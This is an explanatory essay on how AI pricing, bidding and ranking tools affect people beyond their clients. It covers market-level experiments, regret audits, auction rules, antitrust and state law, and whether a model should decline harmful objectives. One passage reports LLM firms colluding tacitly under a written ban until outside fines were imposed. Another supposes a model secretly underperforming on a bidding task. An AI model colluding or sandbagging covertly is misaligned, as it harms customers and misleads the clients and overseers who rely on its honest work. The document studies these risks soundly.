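A French trial of job counselling shows how large the error can be. Private agencies offered intensive help to graduates who had gone at least six months without stable work. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues randomised the offers in two steps (*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, 2012). They first assigned each of 235 local job markets a share of job seekers who would get an offer: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Then they randomly chose which job seekers in each market would get one.

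After eight months, job seekers with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than those without one in the same areas. An ordinary trial would have measured only this difference. But the job seekers without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than people in areas where nobody got one. An offer therefore made people only about 0.4 points more likely to have a stable job than if the programme had never reached their area, and the rest of the 2.5-point difference came from worse outcomes for job seekers without an offer.

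The estimate of 2.1 points is imprecise (significant only at the 10% level), and the loss did not clearly grow with the share of people who got offers. The loss was larger where jobs were scarce, and J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of social programmes, puts it at 7.7 points in the most competitive job markets. J-PAL also reports that the gains from counselling had disappeared after a year. The researchers had no data on job seekers who were not eligible, some of whom may have lost out too. A provider that keeps records only on its clients likewise can't detect losses among other people.

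### When the error runs the other way

An A/B test of a price change can make the change look worse for sellers than it is. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, compared a higher and a lower guest fee on Airbnb. They grouped listings that guests tended to view in the same search. In a quarter of the groups they randomised the fee listing by listing, and in the rest they gave every listing in a group the same fee.

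The listing-by-listing test overstated the bookings lost to the higher fee, because guests put off by it could book a cheaper place nearby. Holtz and colleagues estimate that this switching accounted for about a third of the measured effect.

The same error would affect a test of higher prices in the four-seller market from the pricing section. Raising the price to the monopoly level of 2.05 lowers a seller's profit if it acts alone but raises all four sellers' profits if they act together. An A/B test would lead the provider to drop the idea, while a test on whole markets would show that it raises profits. A provider that used market-wide tests but scored only its clients' profits would therefore get better at finding monopoly prices, so it also has to score the effects on customers.

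### A test sequence for a pricing tool

A provider could work through these steps, starting with the cheapest:

1. Simulate a market and raise the adoption share from none of the sellers to all of them.
2. Use self-play at full adoption. At lower shares, mix the tool with other companies' models, as Lee did, and with older software and prices set by hand.
3. Record the results for customers as well as clients.
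4. Change the deployment settings one at a time and repeat.
5. Randomise the tool or its settings between real markets.
6. Monitor prices after release.

Suppose the four sellers currently charge 1.50 each for goods that cost 1 to make. A provider simulates its new tool and gets the prices below. The prices are invented, but the other figures follow from that market's demand formula. Profits and customers' surplus are per 1,000 shoppers.

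| Sellers with the tool | Their price | Other sellers' price | Each user earns | Each other seller earns | Customers' surplus | Shoppers who buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.50 | – | 121 | 855 | 33 |
| 1 | 1.38 | 1.50 | 129 | 105 | 890 | 28 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 117 | 98 | 908 | 26 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 1.50 | 128 | 159 | 787 | 43 |
| 4 | 1.90 | – | 193 | – | 485 | 144 |

In a pilot with one seller, the user earns 24 more than each of its rivals. Only 8 of that is a gain over the 121 it earned before, and the other 16 is the fall in each rival's profit. Shoppers also gain because the tool undercuts the old price, and they gain more when a second seller adopts it. A provider that stopped measuring once half the sellers had adopted the tool could therefore honestly advertise it as good for shoppers.

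With three users, the copies start to keep prices up. The seller without the tool now earns 31 more than the others, so comparing sellers makes the tool look harmful to its users, but that seller would raise its earnings from 159 to 193 by adopting it. Adopting raises a seller's earnings at every step, so the market will probably end in the last row, where the sellers together earn 287 more than at the start and customers lose 370.

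The provider should keep the result of every run as well as the averages, because copies of one tool can settle at very different prices. It should also force one seller to cut its price for a round and check whether the others punish the cut, as the Q-learning programs in the pricing section did. It should decide in advance what result would make it change the product, such as a 5% fall in customers' surplus at any adoption share.

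Simulations have limits, however. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) point out in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that a pricing algorithm may face conditions in use that nobody thought to simulate. They also cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars polluted less in official tests than on the road.

### Changing the rules but not the models

Bichler and colleagues argue that an audit must look beyond the model and its prompt because deployment settings can matter as much as the model. Chen's *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) offers a way to do this with groups of AI agents. *Red-teaming* means looking for ways to make a system fail. Chen's method keeps the models, their goals and the task the same and changes one rule.

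The test is a game in which three copies of a model each hold some resources and must jointly contribute a set amount. If they fall short, a rule determines which agents are removed. The rule may remove a random agent, the poorest, the richest or the loser of a vote, or it may remove no one until the last round and then remove everyone. Suppose the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 and must contribute 10. The two richer agents could cover the full amount themselves. Under the rule that removes the poorest, they can instead contribute nothing in the first round and let the agent holding 1 be removed.

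Chen ran 33,924 games with seven models. Changing only the rule shifted the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. The best rule for one model could be the worst for another. When the rule removed the richest agent, 9% of Gemini 3 Pro's agents were eliminated, its lowest share under any rule, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had its highest, 58%.

The wording of the instructions alone had a large effect on GPT-5.1. In one-round games, the poorest agent was eliminated in 81% of cases when the instructions said it would be, but in only 22% when they didn't, although the payoffs were identical. In three-round games where the instructions didn't state the rule, the figure was 65%, because the agents could work it out from the first elimination.

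A game about sharing losses is weak evidence about petrol prices, and Chen lists markets as a next step for the method. A provider could keep its model and simulated sellers the same and change only whether the tool has access to rivals' prices, or how often it reprices. The provider would have to repeat these tests after each model update, as Chen recommends, because a setting that is safe with one model may be harmful with its successor.

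### Randomising between towns

A field experiment on a pricing tool would follow the French design, with towns in place of job markets. In each town with two petrol stations, the provider could randomly offer the tool to neither, one or both, then compare margins across the three groups of towns. The towns would need to be far enough apart that drivers rarely choose between stations in different towns.

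The number of towns matters much more than the number of stations. If margins in similar towns have a standard deviation of 20% of the average, the provider needs about 63 towns in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a 5% rise it needs about 250 in each group, which only a large provider has.

Online marketplaces can randomise by groups of similar listings instead of by town, with the same trade-off. In a simulation built on Airbnb data, *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) found that randomising by group removed up to 62% of the error in the ordinary test but made the estimates much noisier.

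Holtz and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested a new version of Airbnb's price suggestions, which recommended higher prices on average. Bookings fell significantly in the test that assigned listings individually, while the test that assigned them in groups showed a smaller loss that could have been due to chance. They estimated that just over half of the first figure was error, but the experiment was too small to confirm this. Hosts could also ignore the suggestions, which diluted any effect.

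Giving a tool to every station in a town is also ethically problematic if simulations suggest that it raises prices at full adoption, because drivers may pay more. The provider could avoid this by experimenting only in towns where all the stations already use the tool. It would switch a random half of those towns to the setting that looks best for drivers, tell its clients, and see whether the stations' margins fall.

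### Regret audits

After release, a tool's records can help show whether a seller is competing. *Regret* is the extra profit a seller could have made by charging other prices while its rivals' prices stayed the same. A seller that keeps its price at 2.05 when cutting it to 1.50 would earn more profit has high regret. Hartline and colleagues propose auditing sellers for regret. Their audit needs a log of prices and sales, and the probabilities the algorithm used to draw each price, but not the algorithm's code.

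A weaker audit compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned. The stronger one measures *swap regret*, which takes each price the seller used and checks whether a different one would have been better on those occasions:

swap regret = max over σ of (1/*T*) Σₜ [*uₜ*(σ(*pₜ*)) − *uₜ*(*pₜ*)]

Here *pₜ* is the price in round *t*, *uₜ* is the profit a price would have earned in that round, and *T* is the number of rounds. σ is any rule for replacing prices, such as "charge 0.60 whenever you charged 0.66". The weaker audit covers only rules that replace every price with a single fixed price.

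Hartline and colleagues give an example in which a seller passes the weaker audit at high prices. Two sellers have unit costs of 0.10 and 0.20. Each shopper's value for each product is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. Under competition, the sellers would charge about 0.50 and 0.55. In the example, the second seller instead charges 0.66. The first charges 0.30 to shoppers it can recognise as willing to pay at most 0.50 for either product, and 0.66 to everyone else.

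| First seller's prices | Profit per 1,000 shoppers |
|---|---|
| 0.30 for the shoppers it recognises, 0.66 for the rest | 178 |
| Best single price for everyone (0.52) | 177 |
| 0.30 for the shoppers it recognises, 0.60 for the rest | 191 |

The seller narrowly passes the weaker audit, because no single price would have earned more than its two prices did. It passes because the discount for poorer shoppers hides its failure to compete for the others. It fails the stronger audit, because it could have earned 13 more by cutting its 0.66 price to 0.60.

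Sellers charging high prices can pass the weaker audit even if none of them has private information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, construct a market in which one seller steers its rival's algorithm into charging high prices. Both sellers pass the audit while earning more than they would under competition.

If every seller passes the stronger audit over a long period, prices approach a *correlated equilibrium*. Prices may move together, for instance because all the sellers know it is a holiday, but no seller could gain by switching from any price it uses to another. When the goods are identical, this leaves little room for high prices, and Bichler and colleagues note that each seller's average profit falls to at most the margin from a single price step.

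The stronger audit can need a lot of data. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a formula for the number of rounds that guarantees a reliable result. That number grows with the square of the number of possible prices, and it quadruples if the auditor wants to detect half as much regret.

A more serious weakness is that an auditor who does not know what a product costs to make has to assume whichever plausible cost fits the seller's prices best. In simulations by Hartline and colleagues, Q-learning programs that had settled on high prices could pass the audit if the auditor allowed for costs far above the true ones. A provider may be able to do better than an outside auditor, because clients often enter their costs into the tool.

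### A clean audit and a high price

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proved that in a market with two sellers, one can have no swap regret and still charge nearly the monopoly price if its rival prices badly in a particular way. Quanta Magazine reported the result in 2025.

Suppose the goods are identical and cost nothing to make, and customers will pay up to 1. The second seller ignores its rival and sets its prices at random, charging 1 about 37% of the time and otherwise something between 0.37 and 1, with lower prices more likely. It can choose the probabilities so that the first seller expects to earn about 0.37 per customer at any price in that range, because a lower price wins just enough extra customers to make up for the smaller margin. A tiny adjustment then makes a price just below 1 the first seller's best choice.

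The first seller therefore charges almost 1 and sells whenever its rival charges 1. The second makes the remaining sales and also earns about 0.37. Customers pay 0.74 on average, although competition would have brought the price close to zero. Neither seller threatens the other, since the second never reacts. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that such a pair can be in equilibrium, meaning neither seller would gain by switching algorithms.

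The second seller would fail the audit because it could apparently have earned nearly 1 per customer, instead of 0.37, by always charging slightly less than its rival. In practice, the rival would soon have responded, and prices would have fallen. The result is consistent with the claim that prices become competitive when every seller passes, but it shows that a provider can infer little about the market from one seller passing.

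The researchers disagree about what to do with a seller like the second one. Hartline told Quanta that he would ban every pricing algorithm that has swap regret. Aaron Roth, one of Collina's co-authors, said that one way for a seller to have regret is "just to be kind of dumb", which has not been illegal. A provider can audit only its own clients, and their rivals may be pricing like the second seller, so the provider should track the prices customers pay as well as its clients' regret.

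### What the rules already require

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including how their recommender and advertising systems contribute to those risks. The risks include effects on elections, public health, children and fundamental rights, so a large platform that tunes its feed for engagement has to examine how this affects its audience. They also include effects on consumer protection, but the Act does not list higher prices among them. The requirement also does not cover a company that sells pricing software to petrol stations, because it is not a platform of this kind.

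Companies that make the most advanced AI models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies that follow the code must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The four risks don't include higher rents or petrol prices, so a provider would have to identify those as a systemic risk on its own.

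AI companies also publish a system card with each major model, which describes tests of the model's abilities and behavior. Tests of business skill usually measure results for the client. In Vending-Bench, for example, a model runs a simulated vending machine business and is scored on how much money the business ends up with.

No provider appears to have published results showing how a pricing, bidding or recommendation tool affects both clients and outsiders at several levels of adoption. The Airbnb experiments come closest, but they measured bookings and spending, which do not show whether guests were better or worse off.

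## Changing the rules of the market

If one provider refuses to sell a harmful objective, its clients may just go to a rival, but they can't do that when a rule covers the whole market. Most of the rules that economists propose follow the principle that each client should pay for the harm its choices do to other people. A shop that had to pay for its neighbours' losses, for example, would advertise only when it gained more than they lost.

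### A charge equal to the harm

A *Pigouvian charge*, named after the English economist Arthur Pigou, is a tax equal to the harm an activity does to others. In the market of a hundred clients, each client that adopts the objective gains 1.95 and harms the other 99 by a total of 4.95. With a charge of 4.95, an ordinary client wouldn't adopt the objective. A new shop that would gain 8 from being noticed would still adopt it, making the market as a whole better off by 3.05, whereas a ban would prevent that gain.

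The authority that sets the charge does not need to know what any client gains, but it does need to know the net harm to everyone else. In the two-shop table, a shop that switches to heavy spending costs its rival 4. If the website that sells the ad space earns 2 more from each switch, the net harm to others is 2, so the charge should be 2. A shop that pays this charge neither gains nor loses by switching, which is right because the switch only moves money between the shops and the website. If the extra 2 instead pays people to produce more ads that bring in no new shoppers, the charge should be 4, even though the shops' own accounts would look the same.

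A charge works best where clients harm one another. It might also help where clients make the same mistake at the same time. For example, a surcharge on the most widely used lending model would give lenders a reason to consider the risk that they all fail together. A charge works poorly for pricing, because sellers that keep prices high already sell too little, and a tax on each sale would make them sell even less.

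### Payments worked out from the bids

An auction can sometimes calculate the harm itself. Under the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) rule, named after three economists, the auctioneer asks what each item is worth to each bidder and chooses the allocation with the highest total value. Bidder *i* then pays

(the most the others could have had without *i*) − (what the others get with *i* present)

Suppose three shops compete for two ad slots. The top slot brings 10 clicks and the lower one 5.

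| | Value per click | Slot | Value won | VCG payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop 1 | 4 | Top | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Shop 2 | 3 | Lower | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Shop 3 | 1 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without Shop 1, Shop 2 would take the top slot, worth 30 to it, and Shop 3 would take the lower one, worth 5. With Shop 1 present, Shops 2 and 3 together get only 15, so Shop 1 pays the difference, 20. Shop 2 pays 5 because it keeps Shop 3 out of the lower slot.

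Under the VCG rule, no shop can gain by misstating its value. If Shop 1 bid low and dropped to the lower slot, it would earn 15 instead of 20. Under generalised second-price rules, if everyone bid honestly, Shop 1 would pay 30 for the top slot and earn 10, but it could earn 15 by bidding low. Varian and Harris (2014) reported in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* that Facebook sold ads under the VCG rule.

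The auctioneer does not need to estimate the harm in advance, but it has to learn every bidder's value and find the best allocation. The payment also covers only losses to other bidders. If more expensive advertising raises the price of shoes, no payment covers the loss to shoe buyers, because they did not bid.

Bidders can also act together. With a single slot, the VCG payment is the second-highest bid, so an agency shared by the bidders can lower it, as in Decarolis and Rovigatti's example.

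A further weakness, which matters more for AI systems, is that charging a client for harm does little if its software isn't trying to maximise value minus payments. In the example with slots X and Y, A's autobidder paid 1 for a slot worth 0.1 to A. The payment equalled B's loss, so A paid for all the harm it caused. The autobidder took the slot anyway because it was maximising the value it won and counted payments only towards a spending limit.

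### Auction formats and reserve prices

Advertising platforms can reduce this waste without changing anyone's objective. First-price rules can keep slot Y with B, although the learning programs that Banchio and Skrzypacz studied bid far below value under those rules.

The platform can also set a *reserve price*, the lowest price at which it will sell a slot. A's autobidder could afford Y only because it won X for nothing. If X has a reserve price of 0.2, A must spend 0.2 on X and 1 on Y, which is 1.2 for slots worth 1.1. That breaks its spending limit, so B keeps Y and the total value rises from 1.1 to 2. Any reserve price between 0.1 and 1 would work. *Robust Auction Design in the Auto-bidding World* (Balseiro, Deng and colleagues, 2021) showed more generally that well-chosen reserve prices can raise the total value when bidders maximise value subject to a minimum return on their spending.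 With ordinary profit-seeking bidders, reserve prices usually raise only the seller's income.

The platform has to know roughly what a slot is worth, because a reserve price of 1.1 would leave X unsold. It also has a reason to set reserve prices high. With a reserve price of 0.95 on each slot, both would still go to the right advertisers, but the platform would collect 1.9 of the total value of 2. Advertisers could reasonably ask for evidence that a reserve price does more than raise the platform's income.

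### Marketplaces that reward price cuts

An online marketplace decides which sellers a shopper sees, so it can make price cuts more profitable. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied rules that give more exposure to sellers that cut their prices. These rules are meant for cases where clients gain at their customers' expense.

An extreme version would show each shopper only the cheapest seller, chosen at random if there is a tie. In the four-seller market from the pricing section, it would have these effects on customers' surplus.

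| Shoppers see | If sellers compete | If sellers keep prices at the level that maximises their joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| All four sellers | 1.02 | 0.36 |
| Only the cheapest | 1.00 | 0.29 |

When sellers compete to be the only one shown, the price falls from 1.33 almost to the cost of 1. But shoppers lose the choice between four different products, and this cancels the benefit. The rule therefore helps only if it ends high prices that would otherwise have lasted.

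The rule makes high prices harder to sustain because a seller that undercuts the others wins every sale instead of about 60% of them. The discount factor needed to keep prices high rises from 0.56 to 0.75. But more patient sellers could still all charge 1.80, and shoppers would then be worse off than under the same collusion without the rule.

Johnson and colleagues also ran simulations with Q-learning programs. Simple rules could lower prices less than hoped because the programs could take turns making the sales and share the profit. To get low prices, the marketplace might also have to consider past prices and treat sellers unequally. For instance, it could keep showing a seller that had already cut its price unless a rival undercut it by a wide margin. Sellers may object to unequal treatment, especially if the marketplace also sells its own products. The remedy also cannot be applied to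 petrol stations and landlords whose customers do not shop through a marketplace.

### Limits on how fast prices can react

A law could instead limit how often sellers change their prices, which would give a seller that cuts its price more time to profit before its rivals respond. This effect is weak in the four-seller market. A seller that discounts future profit by 10% a year would gain from undercutting only if its rivals took about six years to respond. A one-day delay hardly changes the incentive to undercut, provided rivals are certain to notice the cut.

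*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) argues that prices can stay high even without a threat of later punishment. If one seller's software automatically matches any price cut within minutes, a slower rival gains little by cutting. Requiring all sellers to set their prices at the same time would remove the faster seller's advantage.

Perth, in Western Australia, has a rule of this kind for petrol. Stations must report their prices a day ahead and keep them fixed for 24 hours, and the government publishes the prices. In *Learning to Coordinate* (2019), Byrne and de Roos found that BP used its prices to lead competitors towards regular weekly increases, and that margins rose. The fixed timetable did not prevent tacit collusion, and the published prices made it easy for each company to see whether the others had followed.

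### Feeds that reward agreement across groups

One alternative to ranking by engagement is *bridging-based ranking*, which gives higher positions to posts that people on opposing sides approve of.

Suppose a platform has two political groups of equal size. A recipe appeals to 10% of each group, while an insult appeals to 20% of one and 2% of the other. If the platform ranks posts by average approval, the insult wins by 11% to 10%. If it multiplies the two approval rates, the recipe wins by 0.010 to 0.004, and a creator who wants a high position gains more by winning over the less friendly group.

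X uses a version of this idea in Community Notes, a system in which users write corrections to posts and rate one another's notes. The software estimates

rating = μ + *iᵤ* + *iₙ* + *fᵤfₙ*

Here μ is the average rating, *iᵤ* is how generous rater *u* is, and *iₙ* is how helpful note *n* is. The factors *fᵤ* and *fₙ* place the rater and the note on a scale that the software infers from past ratings and that often resembles the political left-right scale. If only raters on one side like a note, the last term accounts for its good ratings and *iₙ* stays low. X displays a note when *iₙ* is high enough.

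*Birdwatch* (Wojcik et al., 2022) tested an early version on Twitter. People who saw notes chosen this way were significantly less likely to share the posts than people who saw no notes. The trial covered only corrections, though, and ranking an entire feed is a much larger change.

Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested a related change to whole feeds on X with 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 American election campaign. For ten days, a browser extension moved posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents or anti-democratic views up or down the feed. People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The effect was small, and creators had little reason to adapt, as in the earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram. A change across the whole platform could have a larger effect, or could lead creators to find new tricks.

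Milli and colleagues found that ranking posts by what users say they want reduced angry and hostile content, but might also show people less from the other side. Bridging-based ranking can bury a minority's accurate complaint if most people would rather not hear it, and most Community Notes never get enough support to be shown. A platform that adopts either kind of ranking when its competitors don't may also lose viewing time to them.

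### Enforcement from outside the model

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares penalties imposed from outside with an instruction not to collude. Its market is based on an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues. Two firms, each run by a language model, sell the same two products and decide each round how much of each to make. The price of a product is 100 minus half its total output. In Lin's set-up, each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and its rival's costs are the reverse.

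If the firms compete, the price of each product is about 63, and each firm earns 1,444 a round. If they divide the market and each makes only the product that costs it less to make, in the most profitable quantity, the price rises to 70 and each firm earns 1,800. The models can't send each other messages, but they see past prices and quantities and keep notes.

The researchers tested three sets of rules:

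- The firms maximised profit with no rule against collusion.
- Each firm's prompt also contained a written ban on collusion and on dividing the market.
- A separate program checked the firms' output for signs of collusion, such as each firm specialising in one product. Another program issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. A firm could recover its good standing by competing again, and notices told both firms where they stood.

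GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of itself and against the other two. Each of the six pairings had 15 runs under each set of rules. The score ranges from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion).

| | No rule | Written ban | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| GPT-5 Mini against itself | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
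| Grok-4 Fast against itself | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |

Outside enforcement lowered the average score in all six pairings. The written ban made no reliable difference overall. It seemed to help with Grok, but GPT-5 Mini's score rose.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result with a condition for deterrence, *pS* ≥ Δπ, where Δπ is what a firm gains by colluding, *S* is the penalty and *p* is the chance of incurring it. With the figures above, dividing the market brings each firm an extra 356 a round. A fine of 35% of its profit would cost it 630, so the fine deters the firm if the chance of paying it is above 56%. If the fine is the firm's whole profit, a 20% chance is enough. Knowing about the penalties was not enough to make the models obey. The system acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

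The study supports the claim that penalties work better than this particular ban, but it is weaker evidence that customers would benefit. The score depends on how far each firm specialises and how far one firm dominates each product, and the enforcement program penalised firms for both. Specialising also has a benefit, because each product comes from the firm that makes it more cheaply. Full division of the market would cost customers 889 a round and earn the firms 711, a net loss of 178. A direct test would compare prices and customers' surplus under the three sets of rules.

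The researchers also chose the penalties after trying several versions but tested only one written ban, and a better ban might have worked. They acknowledge that firms could learn to stay just below fixed thresholds. In a real market, someone would also need current data on every firm's output or prices and the authority to impose fines. A large online marketplace comes closest to having both.

### Laws against agreements

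Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade. Tacit collusion is lawful because it involves no agreement. A practical reason for this rule is that a judge can order competitors to stop meeting but can hardly order a petrol station owner to ignore the price across the road. The law therefore does not prohibit two pricing programs from separately learning not to undercut each other, even if customers pay as much as they would to a cartel.

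It can be hard to decide whether sharing software amounts to an agreement. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests sued hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had licensed the same pricing software. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case in August 2025. By then the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired with one another, and the court held that the separate licences did not themselves restrain trade.

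A different appeals court revived a similar case about Atlantic City hotels, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), hotel guests alleged that the hotels gave their current private prices and occupancy to a shared platform, knew that their competitors did the same, and followed its recommendations at a very high rate. The court found these allegations enough for the case to continue, but has not decided whether they are true.

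These rulings give providers a reason to keep competitors' private data apart. A Justice Department official, Daniel Glad, told companies in September 2026 to "know what data go in" and where the outputs go. That advice reduces the risk from pooled data, but a company can follow it and still use software that keeps prices high by reading public prices.

### What the RealPage settlements restrict

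The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 and announced a proposed settlement in November 2025. The settlement would bar the software from using competing landlords' current private data to recommend rents. RealPage could train its models on competitors' private data only if the data were at least 12 months old, and the models could not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. The company would also have to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' rents, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

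These limits deal directly with a provider that uses one landlord's records to advise another. They may also hurt tenants, because software without current data from nearby buildings may be slower to lower rents in the next recession. The settlement leaves public rents available, so models could still learn from them to avoid undercutting one another. The rule about features seems more promising for that problem, because it covers how the software responds as well as the data it uses.

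Other cases continue. Morrison Foerster reports that the Justice Department has proposed a settlement with another large landlord. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* explains that in July 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee allowed the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia to seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords. The judge did not allow them to seek compensation for residents, whose claims had already been resolved by renters' private settlements. The judge in the District's separate case has cancelled the March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

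### An economic test for an agreement

Lawyers often prove a secret agreement by showing that a firm did something that made sense only if its rivals did it too. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, points out that this is difficult with pricing software, because a firm may profit from buying it whatever its rivals do. He proposes looking at how adopters' prices change with the share of firms that have adopted the software.

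In Harrington's model, adopters' average price stays at the competitive level if firms decide separately whether to adopt. If the firms have agreed to adopt together, adopters charge more as their share of the market grows. As a simple illustration, suppose the adopters charge whatever maximises their joint profit and other sellers respond, with the same demand and cost as in his earlier example.

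| Adoption share | Average price if firms adopt separately | Average price if adopters coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 79 | 79 |
| One half | 79 | 94 |
| 1 | 79 | 130 |

A court could use the right-hand pattern as one piece of evidence of an agreement. But the German petrol stations would probably fail the test because their margins rose with adoption, even though the programs may have reached those margins without any agreement.

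An algorithm can also pass the test and still harm customers through larger price swings, because the test was designed to detect an agreement, not other causes of harm.

### State laws and the First Amendment

Some American states have passed laws aimed at pricing software. California's applies to any industry and took effect in January 2026. The law makes it easier to start a lawsuit over an agreement to use a shared pricing algorithm, and forbids coercing another business into adopting the price the algorithm recommends.

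New York went further on rents. Its law took effect in December 2025 and was the first such statewide ban, according to the trade publication Multifamily Dive. The law covers software that performs a "coordinating function", which means collecting information on rents, supply or leases from two or more landlords, processing it and recommending rents or other lease terms. One provision forbids landlords to set rents based on those recommendations, so tenants would not need to prove that the landlords had agreed on anything.

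In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), RealPage asked a federal court to block the law. On 29 September 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the provision about landlords. As Devlin (2026) explains in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, she held that the recommendations are commercial speech, even though software produces them. The state must therefore show a reasonable fit between the restriction and its purpose. She found that it would probably fail, but called the decision a "close call".

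New York's attorney general had argued that the law regulates anticompetitive conduct and that the recommendation is part of that conduct, according to the legal news service MLex (2026). Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction* reports that she has since asked the court to reverse its decision. RealPage has opposed the request.

Disclosure laws may survive court challenges more easily. In October 2025, another judge in the same court upheld a New York law requiring businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price (The Volokh Conspiracy, *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"*, 2025). A notice may help a shopper who can buy elsewhere, but not one whose local sellers all charge the same high price.

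Even if the rent law survives, it could fail to achieve its aim, because it would not affect landlords who each use a separate system with only their own records.

### McDonald's and its franchisees

A suit against McDonald's raises the same question about a company that uses an AI tool to recommend prices to its own franchisees. A customer filed the proposed nationwide class action in federal court in Illinois in October 2026 (Reuters, *McDonald’s hit with U.S. class action alleging AI-powered menu price-fixing*, 2026). The customer alleges that the tool gives competing restaurants the benefit of data they would not normally share, such as each store's sales (Durbin, *McDonald's sued over AI tool that recommends prices to US franchisees*, 2026). McDonald's replies that the tool is optional, that franchisees set their own prices, and that the tool does not coordinate or fix them.

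Franchisees own 95% of McDonald's roughly 14,000 American restaurants, and the company collects a share of their sales, so its incentive differs from that of a developer that charges a flat fee. With Harrington's figures, the price that maximises two sellers' combined sales revenue is 125, close to the joint-profit price of 130 and well above the competitive price of 79. This suggests that a court or regulator should ask how a provider earns its money as well as what data its software uses. It does not show that McDonald's tool raises prices, and the company's restaurants also compete with other chains.

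### Powers that need no agreement

Some competition authorities can act without finding that anyone broke the law. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can investigate a whole market and impose remedies if a feature of that market harms competition. Germany gave its authority a similar power in 2023. Such an authority could require petrol stations to use a different software setting without proving that their owners had communicated with each other. This power suits cases where tacit collusion harms customers, but investigations take a long time and a mistaken order could affect an entire industry. The authority would also need evidence on adoption and prices that providers do not yet publish.

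France's competition authority is more cautious about new rules. In its July opinion on AI agents, the Autorité de la concurrence (2026) noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic held more than 84% of the sector worldwide. Companies had told it that shopping and selling agents might coordinate prices tacitly, particularly if merchants relied on only a few different agents. The authority thought agents still played too limited a role for algorithmic collusion, because they could not yet negotiate or truly act for a buyer. It recommended applying existing law fully and trying guidelines before new legislation.

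That assessment may not hold for long on the sellers' side. Two months later, Anthropic published its blueprint for an agent that recommends prices to merchants, and an agent can learn that undercutting a rival is unprofitable without negotiating with a buyer. Existing European law might not help either, because its ban on cartels, like the American one, applies only when companies agree or coordinate in some way.

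## Should a model decline to pursue such an objective?

A pricing program that learns by itself not to undercut its rivals usually doesn't break the law. But a business can now give its pricing objective in plain English to a general-purpose AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, and the model could refuse to pursue it.

Refusal is only one of the model's options. Suppose a shop asks it to win as many ad slots as it can. The model could:

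1. comply, and bid to win
2. comply, but warn the shop that its rivals may bid more in return
3. propose a less harmful objective, such as profit after advertising costs
4. decline openly, so that the shop knows to look elsewhere

The model could also pretend to comply and bid badly on purpose. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have, rules this out. If Claude declines all or part of a task, it should be open about that, though it doesn't have to give its reasons. A shop whose bidding tool secretly underperformed would lose money without learning why.

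### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Askell and colleagues want Claude to behave like a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people. When a request could do harm, Claude should consider how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it would affect and how vulnerable they are. It should also consider whether its help makes a difference, and whether it would cause the harm directly or help someone else cause it. An extra $25 a month in rent is a fairly mild harm to each tenant, but a very broad one if millions of tenants pay it. Claude would cause that harm more directly if it set the rents than if it explained how pricing software works.

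They also say that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, because it can leave legitimate work undone. Claude should generally follow a business's instruction if it plausibly has a legitimate reason, even an unstated one, but give less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. An instruction to "maximise profit" has an obvious business reason.

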